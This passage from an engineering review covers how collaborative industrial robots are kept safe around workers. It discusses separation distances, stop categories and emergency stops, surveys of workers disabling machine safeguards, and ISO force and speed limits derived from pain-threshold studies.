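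The survey shows that integrators find the standards restrictive, but not that the standards are stricter than necessary. Integrators profit when robots work fast, and they aren't the ones who get injured. Fraunhofer IPA's European survey is similarly ambiguous. Of the participants with experience of risk assessment, 53% found current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences. But their reasons included both poor economic feasibility and the technology's limited ability to sense its surroundings, so "inadequate" could mean too expensive or unsafe.

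Bajrami and colleagues looked for a way to get more work out of a cell without changing the SSM formula. In most cells, the integrator sizes the protective field for the worst case without knowing where people will stand. The researchers therefore mounted a depth camera in two working cells at two companies and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Software located 18 points on each person's body, tracked each person from image to image and projected their position onto the floor plan to produce a heatmap of where people spent their time. It also distinguished people working at the cell from those walking past.

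The two cells already had laser scanners with two fields. The robot stopped when someone entered the inner, protective field, and it slowed down in the outer, warning field. The best size for the protective field is not obvious:

- A large field lets the robot move fast, because there is plenty of room to stop. But people often walk into it on their way to somewhere else, and each time the robot has to stop and restart.
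- A small field causes few stops, but the robot has to be able to halt within a shorter distance. It must either brake harder, which heavy robots and their workpieces may not tolerate, or move more slowly.

The researchers replayed the recorded movements against each possible field and counted the stops it would have caused. They then added up the time lost to stops and to lower speed, and recommended the field with the smallest total. Most people stood in a compact area in front of the workpiece and rarely entered large parts of the existing field. For one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, about 18%. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

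A shorter distance requires the robot to move more slowly. With the values from Parma and colleagues' example, this reduction would lower the permitted speed from about 1.21 to 0.96 m/s. There is a net gain only if the shorter distance avoids enough unnecessary stops to make up for the lower speed.

The 9% is useful but rests on little evidence. There were only two cells, confidentiality agreements prevented Bajrami and colleagues from publishing all the data, and they call the values indicative. The result also has little bearing on simultaneous work, because at 1.435 m the worker still can't reach the pump while the arm is moving. The method makes coexistence more efficient by having the robot react less often to people who don't intend to work with it.

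Only two companies agreed to take part, and both took considerable persuasion. Companies were unsure about data protection, since the system films people at work. They were also reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change means a new risk assessment. Similarly, in the integrator survey, 66% of respondents expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running.

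Bajrami and colleagues suggest using the method before a cell goes into operation, when there is no approved concept to change. This is hard because the method needs recordings of how people move around the cell, and the researchers found that traffic differed noticeably between two cells of similar size. A factory could perhaps record people at the manual workstation the robot will join, although they may move differently once the robot is there.

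### The case for assuming the worst

An important advantage of the strict distances is that the controller must track where the person is but doesn't have to predict what they will do. The SSM formula already allows for someone walking straight at the robot, so the arm stops in time whether the worker is reaching for a cable, turning to answer a colleague or walking towards it without looking.

This also keeps the measure as easy to test as other fixed limits. A system that relied on workers behaving normally would need evidence of how often they behave abnormally, and nobody has that evidence yet for a new bench.

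Some experts that Fraunhofer IPA interviewed would prefer risk assessments to focus more on likely behaviour and less on theoretical scenarios. The injury records are a reason for caution, because many of the workers who died had done something unusual that an assessment based on a normal shift might have left out.

However, the guarantee has limits. ISO's positioning standard excludes running, jumping and falling. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s, exactly 1.48 m from a person who stumbles towards it at 3 m/s. They would collide after about 0.39 seconds, with the robot still moving at 0.4 m/s. A hand moving at 2 m/s is less of a problem, because it gets 22 cm further than the formula assumes, which the 25 cm allowance just covers if nothing else has used it up. The guarantee therefore does not depend on what the person does, but only up to an assumed speed and only if the sensor can detect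 the part of the body closest to the robot.

Much of the disagreement about SSM is about this assumed speed. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, assumed that a hand at a small table approaches at no more than 0.8 m/s. They tracked the hand with a camera, which let them reduce the allowance for undetected reach to 8 cm. For a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, this gave a protective distance of about 0.35 m. Assuming a hand speed of 1.6 m/s would increase it to 0.53 m.

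The reaction time they assumed also looks too short. They allowed 0.08 seconds for the controller, but the camera updated the hand's position only ten times a second, so the position could already be 0.1 seconds old. Including this delay would add another 11 cm even at the slower hand speed.

Zhang and colleagues used the 0.35 m only as a benchmark in their trials and did not stop the robot when someone came closer. Virtual springs in the control software pushed the arm away from people's hands. Depending on the settings, the arm was closer than 0.35 m for an average of 0.5 to 4.6 seconds, in trials that lasted more than a minute. The arm's only task was to hold its position in the middle of the table while a person placed blocks around it, so the trials don't show that a robot could have done useful work at this distance.

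In Parma and colleagues' example, halving the person's assumed speed would also let the robot move at 0.42 m/s instead of 0.13 m/s at a distance of 0.6 m. But if someone did walk towards it at 1.6 m/s, the whole 25 cm allowance would be used up by the time the arm stopped, leaving no margin for a measurement error or a hand that the sensor had missed.

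## Stopping the robot: emergency stops and monitored stops

The distance formulas treat a stop as a short reaction time followed by steady braking. A real stop has more steps, and some of the danger comes after the arm has stopped moving.

When a hand crosses the light curtain at the pump bench, the curtain sends a signal, the controller processes it, and relays switch to start braking the arm. DGUV counts these steps as reaction time, which is almost constant. The braking that follows varies much more, depending on the load, the speed and how far the arm is stretched out. In DGUV's example of a robot at full load and full speed, the main joints turn another 17° to 63° before stopping, depending on the joint, the reach and the type of stop. At one metre from the joint, 17° is about 30 cm of travel. Manufacturers have to supply such figures, but the integrator still has to check them on the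 real installation.

Once the arm is still, its brakes or motors have to hold it there until the restart. Releasing an emergency-stop button must not set the robot moving again, so someone has to give a separate start command. If a machine blocks the view into a cell, DGUV suggests several reset buttons that a worker presses one after another, so that they have to walk round and look. The controller also has to detect a reset button that is stuck or has been wedged down.

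An emergency stop goes through the same steps, except that it starts with a person's decision instead of a sensor's signal.

### Three ways to stop an arm

The European electrical standard for machines distinguishes three stop categories, which differ in when the motors lose power:

| Category | Power to the motors | What can happen to a held load | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once, and mechanical brakes stop the arm | It gets a jolt and may fall while still moving | Wears the brakes |
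| 1 | Stays on while the motors slow the arm, then goes off | It slows down smoothly but may fall after the arm has stopped | Depends on the drive electronics during braking |
| 2 | Stays on | The gripper can keep holding it | The arm could still move, so its standstill needs monitoring |

Few parts have to work for a category 0 stop, but hard braking wears the brakes, and the stopping distance then depends on how worn, hot or dirty they are. In category 1, electronics slow the arm and the brakes only have to hold it once it has stopped, but those electronics are not normally built for safety functions. If they failed during the stop, the arm could coast or even speed up. DGUV considers this rather unlikely, because the same electronics run the arm in normal production and a fault would probably show up there first. A safety-rated timer also cuts the power after a set time, and newer controllers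 check that the arm is slowing down as planned.

A protective stop can use category 0 or 1, or category 2 if the control system reliably monitors the standstill. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, in Doosan Robotics' cobot manual, sets the emergency stop to "Safe Stop 1", which corresponds to category 1.

The effect on a load also depends on whether the gripper loses power along with the arm. Suppose a vacuum gripper is carrying the 4 kg pump housing at 1 m/s, 30 cm above the bench, when a category 0 stop also switches off the suction. The housing lands about 25 cm beyond the point of release, possibly where the worker's hands are. With a category 1 stop, it would fall straight down because the arm would already be stationary when the suction went off. A gripper held closed by a spring would keep hold of the housing in both cases.

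### Why the emergency stop comes too late at close range

At a shared bench, the worker's hand may be 10 cm from the tool. Suppose the worker is watching the arm and reacts to a wrong movement in 0.25 seconds, about as fast as people react in laboratory tests when they are waiting for a signal. If the emergency stop button is 60 cm away, reaching it takes another 0.3 seconds at 2 m/s, the speed ISO assumes for a reaching hand. The robot then needs 0.15 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², as in Parma and colleagues' example.

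| Arm speed (m/s) | Time to cross 10 cm | Arm's travel before the worker presses the button | Total travel with the button | Total travel with an automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 s | 14 cm | 19 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.2 s | 28 cm | 40 cm | 13 cm |
| 1 | 0.1 s | 55 cm | 90 cm | 35 cm |

At all three speeds, the arm reaches the hand before the worker reaches the button. The button would prevent the collision only if the arm moved at less than about 0.14 m/s. An automatic stop is faster because it eliminates the 0.55 seconds the worker needs to react and reach, but with a 10 cm gap it prevents the collision only at the lowest of the three speeds.

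These assumptions are optimistic. A worker who is looking at the rubber seal might need a full second to notice that something is wrong, and at 0.25 m/s the arm would then travel 38 cm in total. The worker may also have both hands full, or the arm may have trapped the hand closer to the button.

Standards therefore don't count the emergency stop as the main protection. ISO's emergency-stop standard (2015) requires that a single human action can trigger the stop, and treats it as complementary to other protective measures. Doosan Robotics also tells its customers that the button is "not … a safeguard". Gleirscher and colleagues classify the monitored stop as a way to prevent accidents and the emergency stop as a way to mitigate them.

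The emergency stop button is still worth having because it can keep a bad accident from getting worse and covers events that no sensor is set up to detect, such as smoke from a motor or a sleeve caught in the screwdriver. The definition of an emergency stop in ISO's general machine-safety standard, which the Finnish research centre VTT reproduces, also includes damage to the machine and to the work in progress.

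Because people rarely use emergency stops, they tend to assume that the buttons work. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, warns that this assumption makes rarely used safety functions especially likely to be neglected. The red button on a portable teach pendant does nothing while the pendant is unplugged, so DGUV says that unplugged pendants must be stored where nobody will press that button by mistake.

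### When standing still is dangerous

A robot arm can keep hurting a person it has trapped even after it stops. If the gripper pins a finger against the pump housing and the arm then stops, the brakes or motors that hold the arm in place also hold the finger there. Gleirscher and colleagues describe trapping between a robot and a fixed object as one of two main classes of hazard, alongside impact. To free the finger, someone has to back the arm away or release its brakes, and releasing the brakes can let a raised arm sink further onto the hand. A small, controlled movement away from the person would be safer here than stopping immediately, provided the controller can determine which direction is away.

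Losing power can also cause new movements. OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm may drop onto a worker if a line bursts and the pressure falls. *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (Cairnes, Ford and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a gripper should not change state when it loses power, because otherwise an emergency stop could drop something heavy, sharp or fragile. This is a sensible default for the pump housing, but it would also keep a gripper closed around a finger. The integrator has to decide whether a dropped part or a trapped finger is more likely, and may need to add a way to open the gripper by hand.

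Legged robots are the hardest to stop safely because they need power to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh close to 90 kg, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* (2026), and a safety engineer interviewed there warns that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you". A category 0 stop therefore removes the hazard of a moving arm but creates a risk that the robot will fall on someone. Neura Robotics has designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no serious injuries so far, but this is weak evidence of safety because few of these robots work close to people yet. Those that Agility supplies to a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage.

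There is no finished international safety standard for such machines. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, meaning the committee was still reviewing the text. A second part, on integrating these robots into workplaces, will follow. ISO's parallel draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes self-balancing ones. According to the German standards body DIN, work on a European version began in January 2026.

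The committee has moved fairly quickly for this field. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) reports that the project was approved in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aims to publish around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to decide for themselves what counts as a safe stop for a robot that can't simply switch off.

Robots without legs have this problem too. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), Gill-Lakhowal argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, which are the conditions a robot should enter when it loses permission to act. For the arm at the pump bench, the exit state might be standing still with the gripper closed, unless the arm has just touched someone.

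### The monitored stop

The safety-rated monitored stop, which holds the arm still while someone is in the shared space, is a category 2 stop, so the power stays on. According to OSHA, this lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the switching hardware. If anything moves during the standstill, the system triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop.

The robot may also restart once everyone has left, without anyone pressing a button. At the pump bench, the worker could fit the seal and step back, and the arm would start driving screws right away. This is convenient, but if the sensor stops detecting someone who is still inside the cell, the system can't distinguish this from the person leaving, and the arm may start to move. With a manual reset, the same failure would not restart the arm by itself. OSHA therefore requires the system to keep detecting people for as long as they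 are in the protected space.

As a third option, Doosan Robotics lets the worker restart the arm after a protective stop by pushing on it. This works only while the tool tip is inside a zone set up for collaboration. It conflicts with the usual rule for fenced cells that the reset button must be out of reach from inside the cell. At a small bench the exception is reasonable, since the person pushing the arm can see it and expects it to move. However, it does not protect a second person whose hands are behind the arm.

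As Gleirscher and colleagues point out, the monitored stop protects people by ruling out simultaneous work. How much time this adds depends on the task. If the worker needs 25 seconds for the seal and cable and the arm needs 20 seconds for the screws, taking turns requires 45 seconds per pump. Working simultaneously would take about 25 seconds if the steps could overlap. But when the seal has to be in place before the first screw goes in, they can't overlap, and the monitored stop adds little more than the time to brake and start again.

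### Needless stops

A stop is needless if it prevents no harm, for example when a passerby walks through a laser scanner's field. Some needless stops are unavoidable because these fields are sized for the worst case.

The working time lost to stops depends heavily on how the robot restarts. Suppose a worker at the pump bench triggers a stop once a minute. If the arm resumes automatically and loses three seconds each time, the bench loses 5% of its working time. If the worker has to walk to a reset button and each stop takes 12 seconds, the loss is 20%. Frequent category 0 stops also wear the brakes that later stops rely on.

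The more serious worry is that people will disable a safeguard that keeps getting in their way. The main evidence comes from the German accident insurers. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of machine safeguards were disabled, temporarily or permanently. Of the reasons they gave for this, 43% concerned time, such as faster work, pressure to perform or higher output.

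The researchers also studied 202 cases in factories where inspectors had found a disabled safeguard or workers had pointed one out. Most of the machines were not old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. About three quarters of the safeguards had been disabled without much effort. In more than two thirds of the cases where a safeguard had been disabled for a particular task, nobody had restored it for automatic operation, although doing so would usually have been quick. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on these machines, but Apfeld and colleagues caution that the disabled safeguard was not always the cause.

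The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022, this time in all industries. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), the 839 participants estimated that safeguards were disabled on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which was the share of safeguards disabled in metalworking, not the share of machines affected. In the wood and metal industries, the new figure was 39.6% of machines. The share of disabled safeguards could still have fallen, because a machine counts even if only one of its safeguards is disabled. Most participants (57.3%) also believed that the problem had become less common over the past decade.

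All of these figures are estimates by people who chose to answer a questionnaire. Many of them work in safety, so they may notice disabled safeguards more than others do, or companies may hide the practice from them. The estimates are good enough to conclude that disabling safeguards is common, but not to determine whether the true share is 20% or 40%.

The surveys are also not about cobots, and they only partly support the idea that needless stops lead people to disable safeguards. In the newer survey, participants most often linked disabled safeguards to clearing faults (63.3%), followed by setting up machines (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). In these situations the safeguard prevents people from seeing or doing the job, rather than interrupting it too often. Only 14.9% said people frequently or permanently disable protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards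 such as doors. DGUV explains that workers generally find protective devices less of a hindrance. However, a light curtain that stops the arm every minute might be much more annoying than a typical one.

On a cobot, someone could also weaken a protective stop by changing a speed or distance setting in the software, which is harder to spot than a bridged door switch. OSHA suggests checking the safety settings' checksum, a short code that changes when a setting does. An inspector could then see whether someone has altered a limit since the last visit.

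### Better design or fewer stops

The insurers see these figures as evidence of a problem with machine design, while another response is that safety rules should demand fewer stops, since a strict safeguard protects nobody if people switch it off. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* gives shortcomings in the machine's safety concept as the most common cause. An example is a guard that makes it difficult or impossible to clean the machine or clear a fault. Apfeld and colleagues' case studies support this. When people had disabled a safeguard for automatic operation or setting up, roughly 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working.

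The remedy is to build a safe way of doing the task into the machine. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) recommends paying more attention to users' needs, so that they have less reason to disable safeguards. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, from the US automation association A3, advises designers to remove any incentive to take shortcuts. At the pump bench, this could mean a slow mode with an enabling switch for freeing a jammed screw, or a tray placed so that the worker doesn't cross the light curtain to fetch a seal.

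Supervision matters too. About half of the participants in the newer survey knew of a case where a superior had been aware of a disabled safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to tamper with. But supervision alone is not enough, since more than a fifth of machines were affected even where managers did not tolerate the practice. The comparison also doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents, because companies with generally poor safety probably have more of both.

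The two sides are closer than they seem. Most participants in the newer survey (72.4%) favoured "intelligent safeguards", including cameras that can tell people from machinery. These safeguards would work partly by avoiding needless stops. The insurers' objection is to getting rid of stops by accepting less protection. Their position is convincing for coexistence and taking turns, because a better layout or sensor can remove many interruptions without putting anyone at more risk.

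This argument is less convincing when someone's hands are working 20 cm from a moving screwdriver. At that distance, the stops are necessary according to the separation formula. A better layout can't change that, and a stricter supervisor would only keep the arm still.

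## Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting (PFL) allows occasional contact between the arm and a person but limits its force, so the arm can keep driving screws while the worker's hands are 20 cm away. According to IBF Solutions, cobots that rely on PFL usually work without fences.

A cobot enforces these limits through several settings at once. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) used a UR10e with its tool speed limited to 0.75 m/s and its tool force limited to 120 N. Their other robot, a KUKA arm, had a torque sensor in every joint and a limit on external force.

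### Impact, clamping and pressure

If the gripper comes down on the worker's hand in the air, it knocks the hand aside and the contact ends in a fraction of a second. ISO calls this transient contact. If the hand is lying on the pump housing, the gripper traps it and squeezes it against the metal. This is quasi-static contact, or clamping.

People tolerate a short blow better than a long squeeze, so ISO allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second as for longer ones, except on the skull, forehead and face (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

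Force and pressure, which is force divided by contact area, have separate limits. The force limit is usually reached first when a broad surface such as the robot's forearm hits someone, and the pressure limit when an edge or a corner does. A screwdriver bit 6 mm across has an area of about 0.28 cm², so a push of 140 N through it produces a pressure of almost 500 N/cm². The same push through a pad of 7 cm² produces 20 N/cm².

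### From a force limit to a speed limit

A programmer can't set the force of a collision directly, but can set the speed. ISO's 2016 specification links the two with a simple model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. The robot has mass m_R and speed v, the body part has mass m_H and is at rest, and the spring has stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit as follows:

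1. Before contact, the robot has kinetic energy ½ m_R v².
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H).
3. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start. The difference is ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H). This μ is the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses.
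4. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring that pushes with force F stores F² / (2k).
5. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) states that ISO assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula doesn't need this assumption, because the force peaks before any bounce begins.

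The robot's mass in this formula is less than its weight on a scale because the links near the base hardly move. ISO estimates it as m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the mass of all moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the gripper. In their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) calculate 10.9 kg for a UR10e without a payload. At the pump bench, a 1 kg gripper and the 4 kg housing would raise this to 15.9 kg.

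Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce ISO's values for the body:

| Body part | Force limit when clamped | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |

For a hand in the air, the limit doubles to 280 N. The reduced mass is 0.58 kg, so the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.58 × 75,000), or about 1.34 m/s. For the chest, the reduced mass is 11.4 kg and the permitted speed is 0.53 m/s. The hand can take a faster blow because it is light and the robot pushes it away before the tissue has compressed far.

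A clamped hand can't move away, so its mass is effectively infinite and μ equals the robot's mass. The force limit also returns to 140 N. The permitted speed falls to 140 / √(15.9 × 75,000), or 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the speed for a free hand.

The same calculation for different payloads gives these speeds, in m/s:

| Payload, including gripper | Free hand | Free chest | Face | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
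| None | 1.36 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 5 kg | 1.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 kg | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Payload makes almost no difference when the robot hits a hand that is free to move, because the reduced mass of the collision cannot exceed the hand's mass of 0.6 kg. Payload matters much more when the robot hits the chest or clamps a body part.

The 0.13 m/s limit for a clamped hand is about the speed that speed and separation monitoring allowed at a distance of 0.6 m. But under power and force limiting, the arm can keep moving at that speed right next to the worker's hands, and faster on parts of its path where it can't trap anything.

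Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, as if the hand could still move away. This would permit the loaded UR10e to move at 0.67 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 730 N on a trapped hand, more than five times the limit. An integrator should therefore treat the hand's mass as infinite wherever the hand could get trapped.

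### Where the limits come from

ISO sets its limits at the onset of pain. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), this study supports only the pressure limits for clamping. The limits for impacts and for blunt contact came from a literature survey, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary. ISO nevertheless kept them unchanged in the 2025 standard.

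Behrens and colleagues set out to replace these values with measurements. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, though not every volunteer at every place. To test clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin at 1 mm per second until the volunteer, who held a release switch, felt slight pain. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, a little faster each time. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow.

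People differed a lot in how much force they could take before it hurt. From a statistical model fitted to their data, the researchers estimate that slow, blunt pressure on the back of the hand becomes painful at or below about 107 N for half of people, and at or below about 47 N for one in twenty. They propose a limit of 150 N, close to ISO's 140 N.

The proposed limit is higher than the typical person's pain threshold because Behrens and colleagues chose the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, following ISO's limits for clamping pressure. About three quarters of people would feel at least slight pain at this limit, so the name "pain-onset limit" could mislead readers into thinking that such contact doesn't hurt.

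Sex also made a difference at about half the sites. For slow, blunt pressure on the breastbone, the modelled 75th percentile is about 51 N for women and 97 N for men. The proposed limit of 80 N is for a workforce assumed to be 70% male, so it would suit a mostly female assembly line badly. Several other studies tested only men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 male volunteers.

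For some body parts, the newer impact limits are much lower than ISO's. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh with a pendulum and compared the results:

| Source of the limit | Upper arm | Thigh |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | 300 N | 440 N |
| Han and colleagues, cylinder with a 40 mm radius | 272 N | 311 N |
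| Han and colleagues, wedge with a 5 mm edge radius | 168 N | 255 N |
| Behrens and colleagues, foam disc 30 mm across | 115 N | 204 N |

The differences between the two experiments may be due to the contact area and to Behrens and colleagues strapping the body part in place. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so using their values instead of ISO's would cut the speed by more than half for both body parts.

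Others think pain is too strict a criterion. Kirschner and colleagues object that pain thresholds don't reflect how severe an injury would be, which a risk assessment must take into account. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force that first causes pain, and they expect pain-based limits to make cobots slow. Tripling the limit would let the loaded UR10e approach a clamped hand at 0.38 m/s instead of 0.13 m/s.

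But people vary so much that the safety margin is smaller than a factor of three suggests. If the factor applied to each individual, someone who feels pain at 47 N would start to bruise at about 140 N, which is ISO's current limit for a clamped hand. That is a good reason to keep the limit until there are better data on injuries to sensitive people.

### How well the model predicts real collisions

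There are two disputes about the model. One is about the robot's effective mass. ISO's rule gives the same value wherever the arm is, but an arm is harder to push back in some positions and directions than in others. A more exact formula is:

m = 1 / (uᵀ Λ⁻¹ u)

Here u is the direction of the impact, and uᵀ Λ⁻¹ u is the contact point's acceleration in that direction per newton of force. Engineers calculate it from the joint angles and link masses. For a Franka arm, Kirschner and colleagues get an effective mass of 2.9 kg this way, compared with 5.5 kg under ISO's rule.

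Zanella and colleagues simulated a Franka arm in many positions and found that ISO's rule reduces the average permitted speed to between 56% and 90% of what the exact formula allows, depending on the body part. But in positions where the true mass is higher than the rule's estimate, the rule may let the arm move too fast.

The exact formula also needs data that are hard to get. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer's figures for the link masses of only one of their four robots, the UR10e. Even for that model, they used a moving mass of about 22 kg, while Svarny and colleagues used about 30 kg.

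The other dispute is about whether the spring model works. Kirschner and colleagues drove four cobots into a force-measuring device that stood in for a trapped hand. They chose speeds that should have kept the force to 280 N, ISO's limit for brief contact. The force exceeded that limit in five of the eight tests, reaching as high as 427 N.

The exact mass formula allowed the Franka arm to move faster, and the arm then hit the device harder, with 347 N in one position and 413 N in another. ISO's high estimate of the mass seems to compensate for factors missing from the model, such as how quickly the robot detects the contact and how far it travels while braking. Using a more accurate estimate without fixing the rest of the model could therefore make a shared workbench more dangerous.

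Svarny and colleagues measured 934 downward collisions with the UR10e and the KUKA arm. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. It was lower when the arm reached further out or higher up. ISO's formula overestimated the force in some places and badly underestimated it in others.

They propose measuring the force instead. Using collisions at only nine positions and three speeds, they fitted an equation for each robot that underestimated the force by at most 4% for the UR10e and 9% for the KUKA. Each equation applies only to the robot, direction of movement and point of contact it was fitted for.

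The tests also revealed an ambiguity in ISO's definitions. When the UR10e hit the device, it bounced back, so the contact was brief even though a real hand would have had no room to move. The limit is 140 N if the contact is classified by the hand being trapped, but 280 N if it is classified by its short duration. Svarny and colleagues calculate that, in a favourable part of the workspace, the UR10e could move at 0.16 m/s under the 140 N limit and 0.36 m/s under the 280 N limit. Kirschner and colleagues found the same contradiction in the text of the 2016 specification and want separate terms for whether a body part can move and how long the contact lasts.

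Until the model improves, measuring is the safer choice, but it takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one position and one body part. With three contact points and two body parts, this would take more than five hours, and the integrator has to repeat the measurements after every change to the cell. That is a heavy burden for small factories, which often buy cobots to switch between products quickly.

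### What the limits leave out

Sharp tools are the most obvious gap. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO's specification covers only blunt contact and states that sharp contact should be avoided in all cases. The screwdriver bit, for example, exerts a pressure of almost 500 N/cm², about three times the clamping limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for the back of the hand and eight times their limit for the palm. Slowing the arm down doesn't solve this, because even a gentle push can drive a pointed tool into the skin.

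The face's limit of 65 N also keeps the arm at about 0.13 m/s wherever the worker's head might be, including above the bench, since people lean over it to see what they are doing. ISO's table gives no limit for the eyes, and volunteer tests can't easily supply one, because it is hard to imagine an experiment that presses on someone's eye until it hurts. Physicians wouldn't let Behrens and colleagues test even the neck muscle, because a blow there could harm important nerves, so the researchers estimated its limits from the temple.

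Heavy loads make PFL impractical. If a larger arm has 100 kg of moving parts and carries 30 kg, its effective mass is 80 kg, and it may move at only 0.06 m/s where it could trap a hand. At that speed, it takes 17 seconds to travel one metre. Robohub's *Safety concerns for collaborative robots* (2014) reported that cobots at the time carried at most 22 pounds (10 kg) and were far slower than caged robots, and gave contact safety as the reason.

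The limits also apply to each contact separately. If the bench produces 1,000 pumps in a shift and the gripper bumps the worker's hand on one pump in twenty, the worker gets 50 bumps per shift, all within the limits. Zanella and colleagues warn that existing standards don't cover the strain and overuse injuries that repeated or continuous contact can cause. Limits on pain also don't take into account whether the worker is afraid of the next bump. In *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems*, Guertler, Amin and colleagues (2022) found that safety standards concentrate on physical risks and that the research literature pays less attention to psychological ones.

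Defenders of PFL reply that nobody should apply it to the arm alone. Guertler and colleagues recommend treating the arm, tool, workplace and workflow as one system, which is also the approach in the 2025 standard. On the pump bench, the integrator could put a spring-loaded shroud around the bit, leave enough space under the gripper for a hand, and keep the arm below head height.

This reply is convincing for hazards that a designer can remove, but weaker where the job itself creates the hazard, as when the screwdriver has to press on the housing and the worker's fingers have to be close to it to hold the seal. It also relies on the assessor to think of every way the arm could touch someone.

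Assuming the worst case everywhere also slows the robot down. Zanella and colleagues calculated that a Franka arm without a tool could move at 2.2 m/s on average if the only possible contact were hitting a free hand. If the arm might clamp a hand, and the integrator uses ISO's mass rule, this falls to 14% of that speed. If the controller doesn't know which body part the arm might hit and must assume the face, the arm can move at only 0.10 m/s, or 5% of the free-hand speed. These figures come from the spring model, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the loss of speed is clearly large.

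### Softer robots

Better hardware could recover some of this speed. The simplest and best-measured improvement is to round off whatever might hit someone. In tests by Han and colleagues, the upper arm tolerated 62% more force from the large cylinder than from the narrow wedge, and the thigh tolerated 22% more.

A soft cover adds a second spring in front of the tissue. The foam on the blunt probe that Behrens and colleagues used has a stiffness of about 17 N/mm over its 30 mm disc. Combined with a hand at 75 N/mm, the stiffness is 14 N/mm. According to the spring model, the loaded UR10e could then approach a trapped hand at 0.30 m/s instead of 0.13 m/s. The foam would compress by about 8 mm, so it would need to be thicker than that. These are only calculated values, and real foam gets stiffer as it flattens.

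A sensing skin stops the arm when something touches it, but it helps little with the initial impact unless it is also soft. A clamped hand reaches the 140 N limit after the tissue has compressed by less than 2 mm. An arm moving at 0.13 m/s with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, as in the SSM example, travels about 2 cm before it starts braking, so the skin would need at least that much padding to absorb the movement.

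Measurements on the KUKA arm also suggest that more sensitive detection has a limited effect on impact force. When Svarny and colleagues lowered the permitted external torque from 30 to 10 newton-metres, impact forces fell by only about 5% on average. Their UR10e had a commercial skin called Airskin, but they didn't use it in the tests, so it only added 1.8 kg to the robot.

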